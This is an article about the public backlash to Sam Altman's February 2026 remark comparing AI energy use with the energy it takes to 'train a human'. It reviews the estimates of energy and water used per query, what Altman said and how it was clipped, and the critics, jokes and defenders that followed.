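# The public backlash to Sam Altman's "energy to train a human" remark, February 2026

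## The dispute over AI's energy and water use before February 2026

On 20 February 2026, at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, an interviewer asked Sam Altman, chief executive of ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, about the electricity that AI consumes. Altman replied in part that "it also takes a lot of energy to train a human". A clip spread online within a day. People mocked the remark, environmental critics objected, and some essayists called the comparison anti-human. By then, people had been arguing for nearly three years about how much electricity and water AI uses and whether anyone outside the AI companies could check.

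### Training, inference and the watt-hour

A chatbot uses energy at two stages. Training is the one-time computation that produces an AI model from data. Inference is running the finished model to answer a request, and a query here means one request and its answer. Both stages happen in data centres, large buildings full of computers that need power to run and more power, and often water, to stay cool.

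Electricity use is usually measured in watt-hours (Wh). One watt-hour is the energy a one-watt device uses in an hour, so an old 60-watt light bulb uses 60 Wh in an hour. A thousand watt-hours make a kilowatt-hour, the unit on household bills. A million make a megawatt-hour, a billion a gigawatt-hour, and a trillion a terawatt-hour, the unit used for whole countries.

People in this dispute have often cited the energy used per query when the question was how much AI uses in total, or the reverse. In a hypothetical example, a chatbot that handled a billion queries a day at a third of a watt-hour each would use too little energy per query for any user to notice, but its total would be about 330 megawatt-hours a day, or some 120 gigawatt-hours a year.

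Even that multiplication is somewhat unreliable, as Anne-Laure Ligozat, a computer scientist who studies the footprint of digital technology, explained in Science Feedback's *Training and using ChatGPT uses a lot of energy*. A small server can handle a few queries a day, while thousands a day require a different machine, which costs more to manufacture but may process each query more efficiently. Training is even harder to express per query, because each query's share of it shrinks as more people use the model.

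### What the companies published, and what OpenAI did not

Until mid-2025, outsiders mostly had to guess how much energy an AI query used. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang et al., 2025) lists the better-known estimates. In 2023, Alex de Vries estimated that a query to GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, used around 3 Wh. In 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated about 0.3 Wh, assuming newer chips and a more efficient model. EcoLogits, an online calculator, gave a range of 1.83 to 6.95 Wh for a short answer.

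The inputs were so uncertain that they could support almost any comparison. Science Feedback, a fact-checking organisation, examined a French claim that ten GPT-4 conversations a day for a year emit as much carbon dioxide as a flight from New York to Paris. It was able to reproduce the claim's total for the conversations, roughly 992 kg. But when it replaced the "small conversation" with the writing of a tweet, the year's total fell to 124 kg, and estimates for the flight ranged from 322 to 1,000 kg depending on the calculator. Science Feedback concluded that OpenAI had not released enough data to settle the matter.

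On 10 June 2025, Altman published *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay about the approach of superhuman AI. In a parenthesis, he wrote that the average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 Wh of energy, which he likened to running an oven for a little over a second (quoted in Willison, 2025). He put water use at 0.000085 gallons per query, about a fifteenth of a teaspoon, or 0.3 millilitres.

Altman gave no source or method. Gizmodo, in *Sam Altman's Lies About ChatGPT Are Growing Bolder*, reported that OpenAI did not respond to a request for comment. Even David Mytton, who was on Altman's side, could not tell what the number referred to. In *ChatGPT energy usage is 0.34 Wh per query*, he thought most earlier estimates were far too high and was glad to have a real number. But he did not know whether an average query meant one exchange or a whole conversation, which model it covered, or whether it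 included images and uploaded documents. It was also unclear to him whether OpenAI had counted cooling, storage, networking or any part of training, whether the water figure included what power stations consume or only what evaporates at the data centre, and which year and places the figures covered.

Those questions concern the accounting boundary, which determines the energy costs to count. Elsworth and colleagues make the same complaint, that nobody can compare Altman's figure with any other without a stated boundary. The figure is close to Epoch AI's independent estimate and is quite believable for a short text query. It is unclear what else it covers, and OpenAI was not obliged to say, since technology companies have no legal duty to disclose their energy or water use, as Ammon News noted in *Sam Altman would like remind you that humans use a lot*. The June figure was still the one to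 quote when Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) covered the New Delhi interview for Fortune in *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI's massive electricity usage*, although it predated the release of GPT-5.

Two other companies published more that summer. In July the French developer Mistral released a life-cycle analysis of its Mistral Large 2 model, done with the consultancy Carbone 4 and France's ecological transition agency. According to Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025), an answer of 400 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) consumes 45 millilitres of water and emits 1.14 grams of greenhouse gases. Training plus 18 months of use had consumed 281,000 cubic metres of water and emitted 20,400 tonnes of greenhouse gases. Mistral counted the manufacture of the servers, which few others do, but left out users' own devices. It called the study a first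 approximation, partly because there is no reliable inventory of what it takes to make the chips. Mistral's disclosure was the most thorough of the three, but it can't be compared with Altman's on energy because the announcement gave no figure in watt-hours.

Google followed in August with the paper by Elsworth and colleagues, all Google staff, who measured the company's own machines as they served the chatbot Gemini. The median text query in May 2025 used 0.24 Wh: 0.14 for AI chips, 0.06 for the ordinary processors and memory beside them, 0.02 for machines kept idle in case of a surge, and roughly 0.02 for cooling and other overheads. The figure excludes training, the outside networks that carry a query to Google, and users' devices. They also showed how much the result depends on what is counted: including only the AI chips, and only in the most efficient data centres, gave 0.10 Wh for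 the same month.

Google's figure of 0.24 watt-hours per query is a median and Altman's 0.34 is an average, so the two aren't quite comparable. Elsworth and colleagues chose a median because a small share of very demanding queries would pull an average upwards. The water figures differ much more. Google reported 0.26 millilitres per query, counting only the water its data centres consume, while Mistral's figure was 45 millilitres, more than 170 times as much. Mistral counted more kinds of water use, but it also ran a different model on different machines, and the published figures don't show how much each difference contributed.

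The Google paper also reports that energy per median query fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025, mostly through improvements to the models. This implies that the median query in May 2024 used about 8 Wh, more than any outside estimate mentioned so far. Some of the high figures circulating by 2025 may have been wrong mainly because they were out of date.

### Where the bottle of water and the iPhone came from

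The public knew little of this. What most people had heard was that each question to ChatGPT costs a bottle of water.

That claim goes back to a study by Shaolei Ren, an engineer at the University of California, Riverside, and colleagues. They estimated that GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, consumed a half-litre bottle of water for roughly 10 to 50 medium-length answers. They counted both the water that evaporates in cooling the data centre and the much larger amount that power stations consume in generating its electricity. Andy Masley writes in *I might have found the specific way* that the study's figure for on-site cooling was 2.2 millilitres per query at an average American data centre.

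In September 2024 the Washington Post published new estimates from Ren, this time for GPT-4. A single 100-word email now took the whole bottle of water, 519 millilitres. Pastor and Mora, in *Sam Altman Claims ChatGPT's Water and Energy Consumption Is Negligible*, later compared that figure with Altman's fifteenth of a teaspoon, which is about 1,600 times smaller. The method for converting energy into water had not changed much, but the energy estimate had risen from the roughly 4 Wh per query that Ren had assumed for GPT-3 to the Post's figure of 140 Wh for the GPT-4 email.

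Ren has not explained the 140 Wh figure, so Masley tried to reconstruct it from what Ren said on a podcast and later published. Ren's team had estimated that Llama-3-70B, an openly available model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), used 17 Wh to write 500 words, or about 5.1 Wh for a 150-word email. Masley multiplied this by 26, because GPT-4 was rumoured to have 1.8 trillion parameters, about 26 times as many, and got 133 Wh. Ren also said on the podcast that two GPT-4 emails would use enough energy to drive a Tesla Model 3 for a mile, or about 137 Wh each. The close match makes the reconstruction persuasive, but it is still Masley's inference. If he is right, the scaling is the weak step, because GPT-4 was also rumoured to use only a fraction of its parameters at a time. Allowing for this and other errors, Masley thinks the result is 50 to 250 times too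 high.

The claim lost its qualifications as it spread. Masley lists repetitions in Fortune, Futurism, Tom's Hardware and the fact-checking site Snopes, as well as in hundreds of popular short videos. Public bodies also repeated it. *The Real Water Cost of Artificial Intelligence*, a leaflet from the Indiana Geological and Water Survey, put the water used by one conversation with ChatGPT at about 16.9 ounces, the volume of one plastic bottle.

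In New Delhi, though, Altman disputed a much higher figure. Business Today's *It takes a lot of energy to train a human too* (2026) quotes him dismissing internet posts that put water use at "17 gallons of water for each query or whatever". Seventeen gallons is about 64 litres, more than a hundred times the Post's bottle and far more than any estimate above, so he had picked the easiest version of the claim to refute. The most likely explanation is that someone confused ounces with gallons, since 16.9 ounces rounds to 17, but it is impossible to say whether the mistake was Altman's or came from a post he had seen.

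The origin of the iPhone comparison is less clear. TechRound reports that the interviewer, Anant Goenka of the Indian Express Group, cited an earlier conversation with Bill Gates and asked whether one ChatGPT query uses as much energy as 1.5 iPhone charges. Business Today reports that the claim attributed to Gates was one charge per query, down from an earlier estimate of ten. Neither outlet quotes Gates.

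Ren's work is also a plausible source of the phone-charging claim. On the same podcast, he said that writing two emails of 100 to 200 words with Llama-3-70B takes enough energy to charge an iPhone 16 Pro, whose battery holds 13.86 Wh. The Post's figure of 140 Wh for a GPT-4 email is almost exactly ten times that capacity, which matches the "earlier estimate" of ten charges in Business Today's account. This evidence is circumstantial, and the match could be a coincidence. If the link is real, the claims about water and phones that Altman had to answer in New Delhi both come from the same few calculations by one researcher. The figure of 1.5 charges would be about 21 Wh, some 60 times Altman's own figure for a query.

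### Total demand and the public mood

Correcting the bottle of water figure does not change total consumption, which was growing regardless of how much a single query used. The International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy, put data centres at about 1.5% of the world's electricity use in 2024 and projected that their use would grow about 15% a year to 2030, more than doubling in six years. These figures overstate AI's present share because they cover all data centres, including those that store photographs and process payments, but the agency named AI as the main reason for the growth. Business Today reported that the agency also expected data centres to account for more than a fifth of the growth in electricity demand in advanced economies by 2030.

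The load is more concentrated than a worldwide percentage suggests. For the United States, Mytton cites a 2024 national report that forecast use of 325 to 580 terawatt-hours a year by 2028, or 6.7% to 12% of the country's electricity. The top of that range is nearly twice the bottom, which suggests the forecasters knew little about the companies' plans. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports a January 2026 estimate by the technology company Xylem and the research firm Global Water Intelligence that AI's water use would grow by about 130% by 2050.

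Google's electricity consumption kept rising between 2023 and 2024, even as its engineers found ways to use less energy per answer. Within days of the June post, The Decoder's *A single ChatGPT query uses as much energy as a Google search* noted that, by Altman's figure, a ChatGPT query used about as much energy as a Google search had in 2009. It added that people were probably sending far more requests each, and that newer systems that reason at length or act on their own need more computing.

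In June 2025, a Pew Research Center poll found that half of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI's growing place in daily life, while only one in ten were more excited than concerned. Over the following winter, AI's use of energy and water became a concrete focus for that unease. Reporters linked data centres to rising electricity prices, and in December environmental groups asked Congress for a national moratorium on building new ones. The bottle-of-water claim also kept circulating. Masley found it in a Newsweek article of 11 February 2026 about a backlash against AI-generated caricatures, nine days before Altman spoke with Goenka.

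## What Altman said in New Delhi on 20 February 2026

Altman made the remark at an Express Adda, a live interview event hosted by the newspaper The Indian Express. The India AI Impact Summit had opened on 16 February at Bharat Mandapam, a convention centre in New Delhi. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman’s AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak* reported that the interview took place on the sidelines of the summit that Friday. Days earlier, Altman had written that India had 100 million weekly ChatGPT users, more than any country except the United States, according to The Morung Express' *India has all ingredients to lead in AI* (2026).

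Anant Goenka asked Altman more than 40 questions in an hour. Stellar Moments' *Sam Altman Unfiltered* (2026), a summary of the whole session, describes the format as part interview and part game. On jobs, Altman said that people who panicked during the Industrial Revolution had been "shockingly wrong", a line that Northeast Herald's *OpenAI chief Sam Altman says AI will reshape jobs* highlighted. He also talked about China and Elon Musk, and called the idea of putting data centres in space ridiculous.

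That pace left little room for follow-up questions. In *Absurd Altman, Absent Aravind*, a Hindustan Times columnist was surprised that the host kept smiling and did not challenge the energy comparison. Some of the audience laughed at the words "train a human", Quiroz-Gutierrez reports, though it is unclear whether they were laughing with Altman or at him. The Indian Express later put the entire conversation on YouTube, as heise's *Sam Altman* notes, so anyone who had seen only the short clip could check what came before it.

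### Water, then total energy

The exchange about resources began with water. Altman rejected the claim that each query uses 17 gallons as "completely untrue, totally insane". He acknowledged that water had been a real concern when OpenAI's data centres relied on evaporative cooling, which consumes water by letting it evaporate to cool the building. He said the data centres no longer used this method.

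Altman then conceded that it was "fair" to worry about AI's total energy consumption, as opposed to the amount per query, because people everywhere now use AI so heavily. He said that "we need to move towards nuclear or wind and solar very quickly". The fullest wording is in *Sam Altman Says It Takes 20 Years of Food to Train a*, a VibecodedThis blog post that is otherwise a weak source.

Accounts differ on what prompted this concession. Quiroz-Gutierrez writes that Goenka had already moved on to electricity. In Gizmodo's *Sam Altman*, the concession comes directly after the water answer. The word "though" fits that order better, since it contrasts a fair worry with the unfair one Altman had just dismissed. If that order is right, Altman brought up AI's total energy use himself. It's also unclear whom he meant by "we". Gizmodo understood him to be leaving the problem to the energy industry,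 but he could equally have meant governments, or everyone including OpenAI.

He had good reason to concede the point, because he forecast enormous growth elsewhere in the same hour. He asked how many GPUs, the chips that run most AI models, each person would want working for them. He said some people answer a thousand, which would come to eight trillion chips for eight billion people. He called the construction ahead the most expensive and complex infrastructure project the world had ever taken on together.

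### What Goenka asked about Bill Gates

Goenka's next question drew on an earlier conversation with Bill Gates, who had been due to give a keynote at the summit but had dropped out hours beforehand.

The question compared the energy used per query to iPhone charges. TechRound and Ammon News give the figure as 1.5 charges, while VibecodedThis gives it as one. Altman's reply, "There's no way it's anything close to that much," also fits a question about a quantity. VibecodedThis adds that he then said it was "way, way, way less".

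It is less certain whether Goenka also brought up the energy efficiency of the human brain. Altman's next words were about something "always unfair in this comparison", and the comparison he described was between AI and people, not iPhones. He may have been responding to something else Goenka had said about Gates, or he may have moved from phones to people on his own because he had an argument about people ready. The published accounts of the question support attributing only the iPhone part to Goenka.

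How to judge Altman's answer depends on what Goenka asked. If Goenka asked about the brain, Altman was responding to a comparison someone else had introduced. If the question was only about phones, Altman had already answered it when he said the figure was far too high, and everything he said about people went beyond it.

### The remark itself

The clip that circulated afterwards starts at this point. Tom's Hardware's *AI energy efficiency comparisons ‘unfair’ bleats Sam Altman, citing amount of energy* quotes its opening, in which Altman complained that people compare "how much energy it takes to train an AI model" with what "it costs a human to do one inference query", by which he meant answering one question.

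"But it also takes a lot of energy to train a human," he went on. He put the preparation at "like 20 years of life", plus everything a person eats over those years, "before you get smart".

Altman then said that training a human had also taken the evolution of "the hundred billion people that have ever lived", who had learned to avoid predators and to "figure out science and whatever to produce you". He trailed off with "and then you took whatever, you know, you took". *Sam Altman Is Losing His Grip on Humanity* (2026), Kritik Bakis' reprint of an essay by Atlantic staff writer Matteo Wong, has the longest quotation. Altman's round figure is reasonable, since Wong puts the total at 117 billion.

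Altman ended by saying that people should compare the energy ChatGPT needs to answer a question "once its model is trained" with the energy a human needs to answer the same question. He thought that AI had "probably" drawn level with people in energy efficiency already, "measured that way".

### The argument in steps

Without the asides, the argument runs as follows:

1. Critics compare the energy used to train an AI model with the energy a person uses to answer one question.
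2. That comparison counts the model's preparation but leaves out the person's.
3. People need preparation too: about 20 years of food and, before that, the evolution and accumulated learning of some 100 billion people.
4. A fair comparison treats both sides alike.
5. It should therefore leave out preparation on both sides, and compare a trained model answering a question with a person answering it.
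6. On that measure, AI has probably already caught up.

Altman did not spell out the fourth step, but the words "fair" and "unfair" don't make much sense without it.

Altman made two claims, and one could be right while the other is wrong. His complaint about unfair comparisons is about which energy gets counted, and here he has a point. Comparing the energy used to train a model with the energy a person uses to answer one question is a mistake, whatever the numbers are. It is like comparing the energy used to build a railway with the petrol used on one car journey.

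The claim that AI has caught up does not follow from the complaint. Supporting it requires figures for the energy a trained model uses per answer and the energy a person uses. Altman had published the first, 0.34 Wh, without explaining it, but none of the quotations from the interview includes the second. He qualified the claim with "probably", which Outlook Business' *Sam Altman argues AI training is energy-efficient compared to the 20-year human* left out when it quoted him. Whether he was right depends largely on how long the person takes and which parts of the body's energy use count.

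Altman's final comparison leaves out the 20 years of food and the 100 billion ancestors. He mentioned them to show that preparing a person takes energy too, and then proposed to ignore preparation. His phrase "measured that way" comes straight after he describes comparing one answer with another, so that must be the measure he meant. In the quoted passage he never said that a model takes less energy to train than a person takes to raise. Several writers missed this. Tom's Hardware took him to mean that AI comes out level once human evolution is counted. Outlook Business's headline has him arguing that training an AI is energy-efficient compared with 20 years of human learning, and VibecodedThis also thought he had said that training a human takes more energy than training a model.

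Altman was partly to blame for the confusion, because he spent most of the answer on food and evolution and only a sentence or two on the comparison he favoured. The evolution part also weakens his case. Twenty years of food can be attributed to the one person who ate it, but the history of the species lies behind AI as well. Tom's Hardware made this objection by joking that aliens had not supplied the blueprints for ENIAC, an early electronic computer. The problem is clearer still with science, which people learn from other people rather than inherit in their genes, and which AI models learn from text that people wrote. If the work of discovering it counts towards the energy needed to train a human, it should count towards the energy needed to train a model too.

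It is also unclear whom Altman was answering. He named no one who compares a model's training with a single human answer. The claims he had just dismissed, about gallons of water and iPhone charges, concerned queries, not training or people. Someone may well have made the comparison he described, but that was not what had made ChatGPT's resource use a public issue.

The argument also does not address total energy consumption, which Altman had called a fair concern a moment earlier. As VibecodedThis points out, he had already supplied the strongest objection to his own comparison. Leaving out training is also convenient for OpenAI, because the company keeps training new models and the energy this takes is part of the total.

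### What he did not say

Altman compared people and AI on one measure, the energy needed to answer a question. He did not say that people waste energy or that energy should go to AI at their expense, and he said nothing in that answer about what people or AI are worth.

Altman's other answers that day suggest he didn't think people and AI were interchangeable. Stellar Moments reports that he named fine art as the profession least vulnerable to AI. He said the price of art made by humans had gone up since image generators arrived, because people care about who made it. Asked about happiness, he said he would never ask ChatGPT how to be happy and "would rather ask a wise person".

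In the essay that Kritik Bakis reprinted, Wong still argued that comparing chatbots with humans at all suggests that Altman sees people and machines "on equal terms". Wong inferred this from the choice of comparison, and the other answers count against it. But Altman did describe growing up as being trained and answering a question as an inference query, when he could have made the same argument by saying that it takes a lot of energy to raise and educate a person.

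### Forbes India and Dario Amodei

Wong did not think Altman had simply misspoken in a fast interview with 40 questions, because Altman had said the same thing to another publication and the head of a rival company had recently said something similar.

The other publication was Forbes India, to which Altman made "an almost identical statement" at the same summit, according to Wong. Wong does not quote it, so it is unclear from the essay whether that version also included the food and the 100 billion ancestors, or whether it came before or after the interview with Goenka. If Wong's description is accurate, though, a slip is very unlikely, because people do not usually make the same slip twice in a week. The wording in New Delhi also suggests that the remark was not a slip. Altman called the comparison "always" unfair, as though he had often met it, and his reasoning follows clear steps. The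 end of the sentence about evolution sounds more improvised, so most likely he had the argument ready and made up some of the wording as he went.

The rival was Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. According to Fortune (2026), he made his comparison in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on Friday 13 February, a week before Altman made his. There is no sign that the two men had coordinated their remarks. The day before the Express Adda, they stood side by side for a photograph with Prime Minister Narendra Modi and other AI executives. The group raised their joined hands, but Altman and Amodei refused to hold each other's.

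Amodei was talking about data, not energy. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Patel raised an objection that he associated with the computer scientist Rich Sutton: if AI models could really learn as humans do, they would not need billions of dollars' worth of data and computing to pick up skills such as using a spreadsheet. Amodei agreed that there was a puzzle, since a model processes trillions of tokens in pre-training, the first and broadest stage of training, and no human ever sees trillions of words.

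Amodei's explanation was that a model begins as random numbers, while evolution has already given a human brain much of its structure. Pre-training therefore has to do some of what evolution did for people, as well as some of what people do by learning. He placed it "somewhere between the process of humans learning and the process of human evolution". He likewise placed what a model picks up within a single conversation between long-term and short-term human learning. He was tentative, saying that he did not know the full answer and that some kinds of human learning have no counterpart in AI.

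Patel was not fully persuaded. He asked why companies put so much effort into training models on particular tools if models can learn quickly within a conversation. Amodei replied that the aim was to give models enough variety to generalise, and that no one was trying to teach them every skill one by one.

Both men treated evolution as part of what makes a person intelligent, and so as relevant to comparing people with AI. Amodei used the idea to explain a weakness of AI models, their need for far more data than a person, and much of his answer was about how they differ from people. Altman used it to defend AI against a complaint about its energy use. He also described human life in terms taken from machines, while Amodei did the reverse, and it was Altman's phrase, "train a human", that people repeated.

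Wong concluded that the comparison is "a common, calculated position within the AI industry". "Common" is fair if Wong meant only that AI executives compare training with evolution and human learning. The Forbes India interview is some evidence that Altman's use of the comparison was calculated. Amodei's answer does not show that he shared Altman's view of energy, and it reads more like an attempt to think through a technical problem than a rehearsed remark.

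## The first week: online ridicule and news coverage

### The clip posted on 21 February

On Saturday 21 February, the day after the interview, an X account called Chief Nerd posted a video of Altman's answer, starting at his complaint about an unfair comparison. Tom's Hardware and TechSpot both embedded the post in their reports, but neither gave a view count.

The video left out everything Altman had said just before: his answer about water, his reply about iPhone charges, his call for nuclear, wind and solar power and, most importantly, his concession that worry about AI's total energy use was fair. Someone who saw only the clip could easily conclude that Altman had responded to concerns about AI's electricity use only by talking about people and their food.

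The text above the video cut even more of Altman's remark. It quoted him as saying that people talk about the energy it takes "to train an AI model", followed by an ellipsis and "But it also takes a lot of energy to train a human". In a fuller quotation from the Indian broadcaster NDTV, the omitted words are "relative to how much it costs a human to do one inference query".

Without those words, Altman seems to be comparing a model's training with a human upbringing, when he was complaining that critics compare it with a single human answer. The text also ended before his final comparison of one answer with another. People who only read the post missed both parts, though the full video included them. This probably explains much of the confusion over what he was claiming, but not all of it, since Tom's Hardware quoted the missing words and still misread the conclusion.

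The shortened sentence spread to news reports. The American Bazaar, a news site for Indian Americans, printed it with the ellipsis. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East and the Indian site Firstpost dropped the ellipsis, so the two halves read as consecutive sentences. TechSpot, in its own account, replaced the same missing words with "he said."

### From X to the newspapers

By Monday 23 February TechCrunch had reported the interview, and Slashdot, a technology forum, opened a discussion of TechCrunch's story. The summary in Slashdot's *Sam Altman Would Like To Remind You That Humans Use a Lot* (2026) was more complete than the clip. It included Altman's concession about total energy, his full complaint about training and inference, and his claim that AI had probably caught up with humans in energy efficiency per query.

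The comments beneath it were still hostile, and several of the first ones called Altman a sociopath. Missing context cannot explain all the anger, because these readers had the context in front of them. Some had no doubt already seen the clip, and people on forums do not always read the summary, but many would probably have disliked the comparison in any version.

The Guardian had also covered the remark by that Monday. Newser's *Altman* (2026), a digest of the Guardian's report published that evening, ran under a line about OpenAI's boss backing clean energy. Fortune followed in the early hours of Tuesday 24 February, American time, and Firstpost later that day. Gizmodo also covered it that week. By Friday the 27th, writers had taken up the argument in longer essays such as Wong's, which Kritik Bakis reprinted. The Manila Times report appeared on the 28th.

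Some reports gave a different account of what Goenka had asked. According to The American Bazaar, the question concerned Bill Gates's suggestion that the efficiency of the human brain proves AI can become more efficient too. TechCentral.ie, an Irish site that credited CNBC, described Gates's point in the same way. If they are right, humans had already come up before Altman answered, which would help explain his phrase "this comparison". Although the two accounts are too similar to treat as independent and neither quotes Goenka, they weaken the case that he asked only about phones.

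### Sridhar Vembu, Matt Stoller and other critics

Reporters named Sridhar Vembu, a technology billionaire who had been at the summit, as one of the critics. Vembu is co-founder and chief scientist of the Indian software company Zoho. The American Bazaar quoted his post on X, in which he rejected the idea that people should "equate a piece of technology to a human being". MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East quoted more of the post, in which Vembu wrote that he worked as a technologist for a world where technology does not dominate people's lives, and that it should "quietly recede into the background".

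Vembu's objection concerned the place technology ought to have, not any number, so it would stand even if a chatbot did use less energy than a person to answer a question. It was also fairly restrained, in that he did not accuse Altman of wanting to replace anyone.

Matt Stoller of the American Economic Liberties Project, a Washington group that campaigns against corporate monopolies, was blunter. He wrote on X: "He's saying a really big spreadsheet and a baby are morally equivalent." Altman had not said this. Stoller, like Wong, inferred it from Altman's choice of comparison. The post was effective because it mentioned a baby, while Altman had described a child's growth as 20 years of food without mentioning the child.

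Most of the other critics in the coverage were anonymous. The American Bazaar quoted an X user who said that nobody who talks about humans this way should have a job affecting other humans. NDTV cited a Reddit user who found the remark among the most frightening things they had ever heard a "techbro" say, because Altman did not seem to understand that human life has value beyond a cost-benefit analysis. Another Reddit user said it reminded them of someone who had argued that healthcare should not be for everyone, since not everyone is essential. Tom's Hardware mentioned people who wondered whether Altman wanted resources diverted from human to machine intelligence.

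The word "dystopian" appears in accounts of the backlash by NDTV, The American Bazaar and Gizmodo, and two of the three also report "anti-human" or a variant spelling. Many people may have used those words, or reporters may have picked the same popular posts. None of the three outlets explained how it chose its examples or counted how many replies were hostile. Their accounts are good evidence of what critics objected to, but not of how many critics there were. The Pew poll of June 2025 is a better guide to public opinion, even though it predates the remark by eight months.

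The anger came from more than one political side. On Slashdot, one commenter made a complaint from the left, calling Altman the sad face of "late stage unregulated capitalism". Another complained that ordinary people were "forced to buy shitty squiggly light bulbs" and fined over their lawns, and asked why AI companies could then strain the power grid as they liked. This commenter, whose resentment of energy-saving rules is more common on the American right, wanted all AI and cryptocurrency computing in the United States switched off for three months to see what happened to electric bills. The two would probably disagree about most environmental policy, but both thought Altman was lecturing people who had less power than he did.

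### The jokes

Slashdot's thread drew 142 comments. People also shared TechCrunch's story on Lemmy, a Reddit-like network of independently run forums, and made much the same jokes there.

Most of these commenters thought Altman was proposing that people and AI compete for energy, and they imagined AI winning. A Slashdot user described someone telling an AI agent to solve the energy crisis and the agent killing everybody. Under the Tom's Hardware article, a reader said the logical next step was to slaughter all humans and leave the efficient AI running, and another replied that this would make a great film. In another Slashdot comment, someone suggested killing the richest people first, whose assets could pay off the public debt.

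One such comment, on Slashdot, included a serious point. The commenter wrote that getting rid of half the world's people, as the comic-book villain Thanos planned, would get rid of half its problems, but that nobody was likely to volunteer. The commenter added that people cannot control how many humans there are but can control how much electricity goes to AI. Slashdot readers gave the comment a score of five, the site's maximum.

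A second set of jokes treated people as fuel or food. Someone on Slashdot asked whether data centres could run on people. Lemmy users proposed eating technology executives, composting them to grow vegetables, or burning them in the data centres.

Other jokes treated family life as an expense. One Slashdot commenter joked that Altman would consider a family reunion picnic a waste of resources, and that ChatGPT saves a lot by never having to send a daughter to piano lessons. This is perhaps the most telling of the jokes because it only slightly extends Altman's own description of growing up, without bringing in killer robots.

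Some users also joked about what the energy produces. A Slashdot user wrote that putting 50 gigajoules into a human over 20 years produces an adult, while putting the same energy into AI produces "an offensive bogus video ad for a political campaign". A Lemmy user made the same point, citing a chatbot that tells people to glue the cheese to their pizza.

The political ad and glued pizza jokes are better criticism than the extermination jokes, which mock a proposal Altman never made. Someone could accept his comparison of energy per answer and still make the ad and pizza jokes, because they are about whether the answers are equally good, which he had not discussed.

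Some of the mockery came from the power industry. Energy Central's *Sam Altman defends AI resource usage* responded, "Good luck fitting that metaphor into a rate case". A rate case is the formal proceeding in which an American utility asks a regulator to approve its prices. The article then cited the government estimate that data centres could use 12% of the country's electricity by 2028. Regulators deciding who should pay for new power stations need to know total demand, and the energy used to raise a child doesn't help them work that out.

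### People who defended him

Altman had defenders, though many were defending his answer about water. Firstpost's report *AI vs Climate* (Gusain, 2026) described "both applause and outrage" on social media. Gusain attributed the applause to unnamed people who thought Altman was right to call out misinformation.

Readers also argued about water in the comments under TechSpot's *Sam Altman compares AI energy use to the cost of "training" humans*. One complained that data centres use up clean fresh water, which is scarce in the western United States, where people have been pumping aquifers dry for decades. Another replied that water covers more than 70% of the earth and is "the least scarce thing ever", and mentioned closed-loop cooling, which recirculates the same liquid. Someone in the thread claimed to have found Altman's alternate account. The point about closed-loop cooling was reasonable,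 but the one about the oceans was not, because data centres generally don't use seawater for cooling.

The most careful defence of the energy comparison came from a Slashdot commenter, who was answering another user's claim that a human brain can make intelligent decisions on one burger while AI is hopelessly inefficient. The commenter calculated that the energy in a Big Mac, about 570 kilocalories, would run an H100, a widely used AI chip, for about an hour and a quarter at 500 watts. In that time, the commenter estimated, the chip could make a few thousand pictures, while an artist might struggle to finish one.

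Critics replied that while a brain works on a task, it also runs the body and makes sense of what the person sees and hears. The defender agreed that the brain is probably more efficient per operation, but maintained that it is generally less efficient per task, which is closer to what Altman had claimed. The defender concluded that Altman was "not wrong... on this specific point", but blamed OpenAI's total demand, his "wild energy needs", on a wish to be first to build artificial general intelligence, a system that could match people at most kinds of thinking.

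A German user felt that Altman had a point, given daily commutes and all the infrastructure needed to keep people in pointless office jobs, but couldn't say how strong a point it was. Another commenter, responding to the charge that Altman was destroying the planet, said it was the public who used his models. A third disagreed with Altman about many things but was tired of both sides, one talking as if AI would dry up the oceans and the other replying that humans use energy too. This commenter wanted people to look up some numbers.

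The figures that commenters had looked up did not agree. One critic in the same thread assumed that a poor-quality AI answer uses 40 Wh, nearly 120 times the 0.34 Wh that Altman had published. A chatbot would be far less energy-efficient than a 15-watt brain at 40 Wh per answer, but may well be more efficient at 0.34 Wh. The commenters were repeating a dispute from the previous three years, with no new information from OpenAI.

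News coverage included hardly any defense of Altman's comparison. Fortune, NDTV and The American Bazaar quoted no one defending it. No well-known person appears among its defenders on the forums, although one could have posted under a pseudonym.

### What the news reports added

Headlines gave readers quite different impressions of the interview. TechRadar's headline, *Sam Altman says ChatGPT water use claims are 'completely untrue'*, added that he "admits AI energy use is a concern" but left out his remark about humans. Futurism described Altman in its headline as fuming that people take longer to train than an AI and "Eat All That Wasteful Food", although he had not called food wasteful. The picture below the headline showed Altman among five blue babies.

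Landymore's article, *Sam Altman Fumes That It Takes Longer to Train a Human*, was more thoughtful than its headline. He accepted that raising people takes a lot of resources and that they ought to cut their emissions and eat less meat. But he argued that farming feeds people and fuel keeps them warm, and asked what the electricity used by AI was for. His answers included unreliable chatbots, fake images and AI companions that encourage suicidal users. The question is a good one, but his list is one-sided because it leaves out every use that people find worthwhile. Landymore also asked why OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon did not publish how much energy and water they use for AI if it was as efficient as Altman claimed.

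Gizmodo also complained about secrecy. It reported that nondisclosure agreements often bind data centres' employees and business partners, so researchers have trouble getting the figures even from people who know them. This helps explain why the numbers on Slashdot varied so much.

Quiroz-Gutierrez of Fortune did the most to check Altman's answer about water. According to the January report by Xylem and Global Water Intelligence, 56% of the world's data centres still use some form of evaporative cooling, though OpenAI may have given it up. He also described OpenAI's 800-acre site in Abilene, Texas, where a closed-loop system will need 8 million gallons (about 30 million litres) of city water for the initial fill. This supports Altman's claim that the company has changed its methods, but shows that the new ones still use water.

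Fortune also printed, without dwelling on it, a projection from the same report that is more awkward for Altman. The water needed to make chips for data centres is projected to rise from about 4.1 trillion litres a year to 29.3 trillion by 2050. That increase of about 25 trillion litres is roughly five-sixths of the total projected increase of about 30 trillion, so giving up evaporative cooling in data centres would leave most of the growth untouched.

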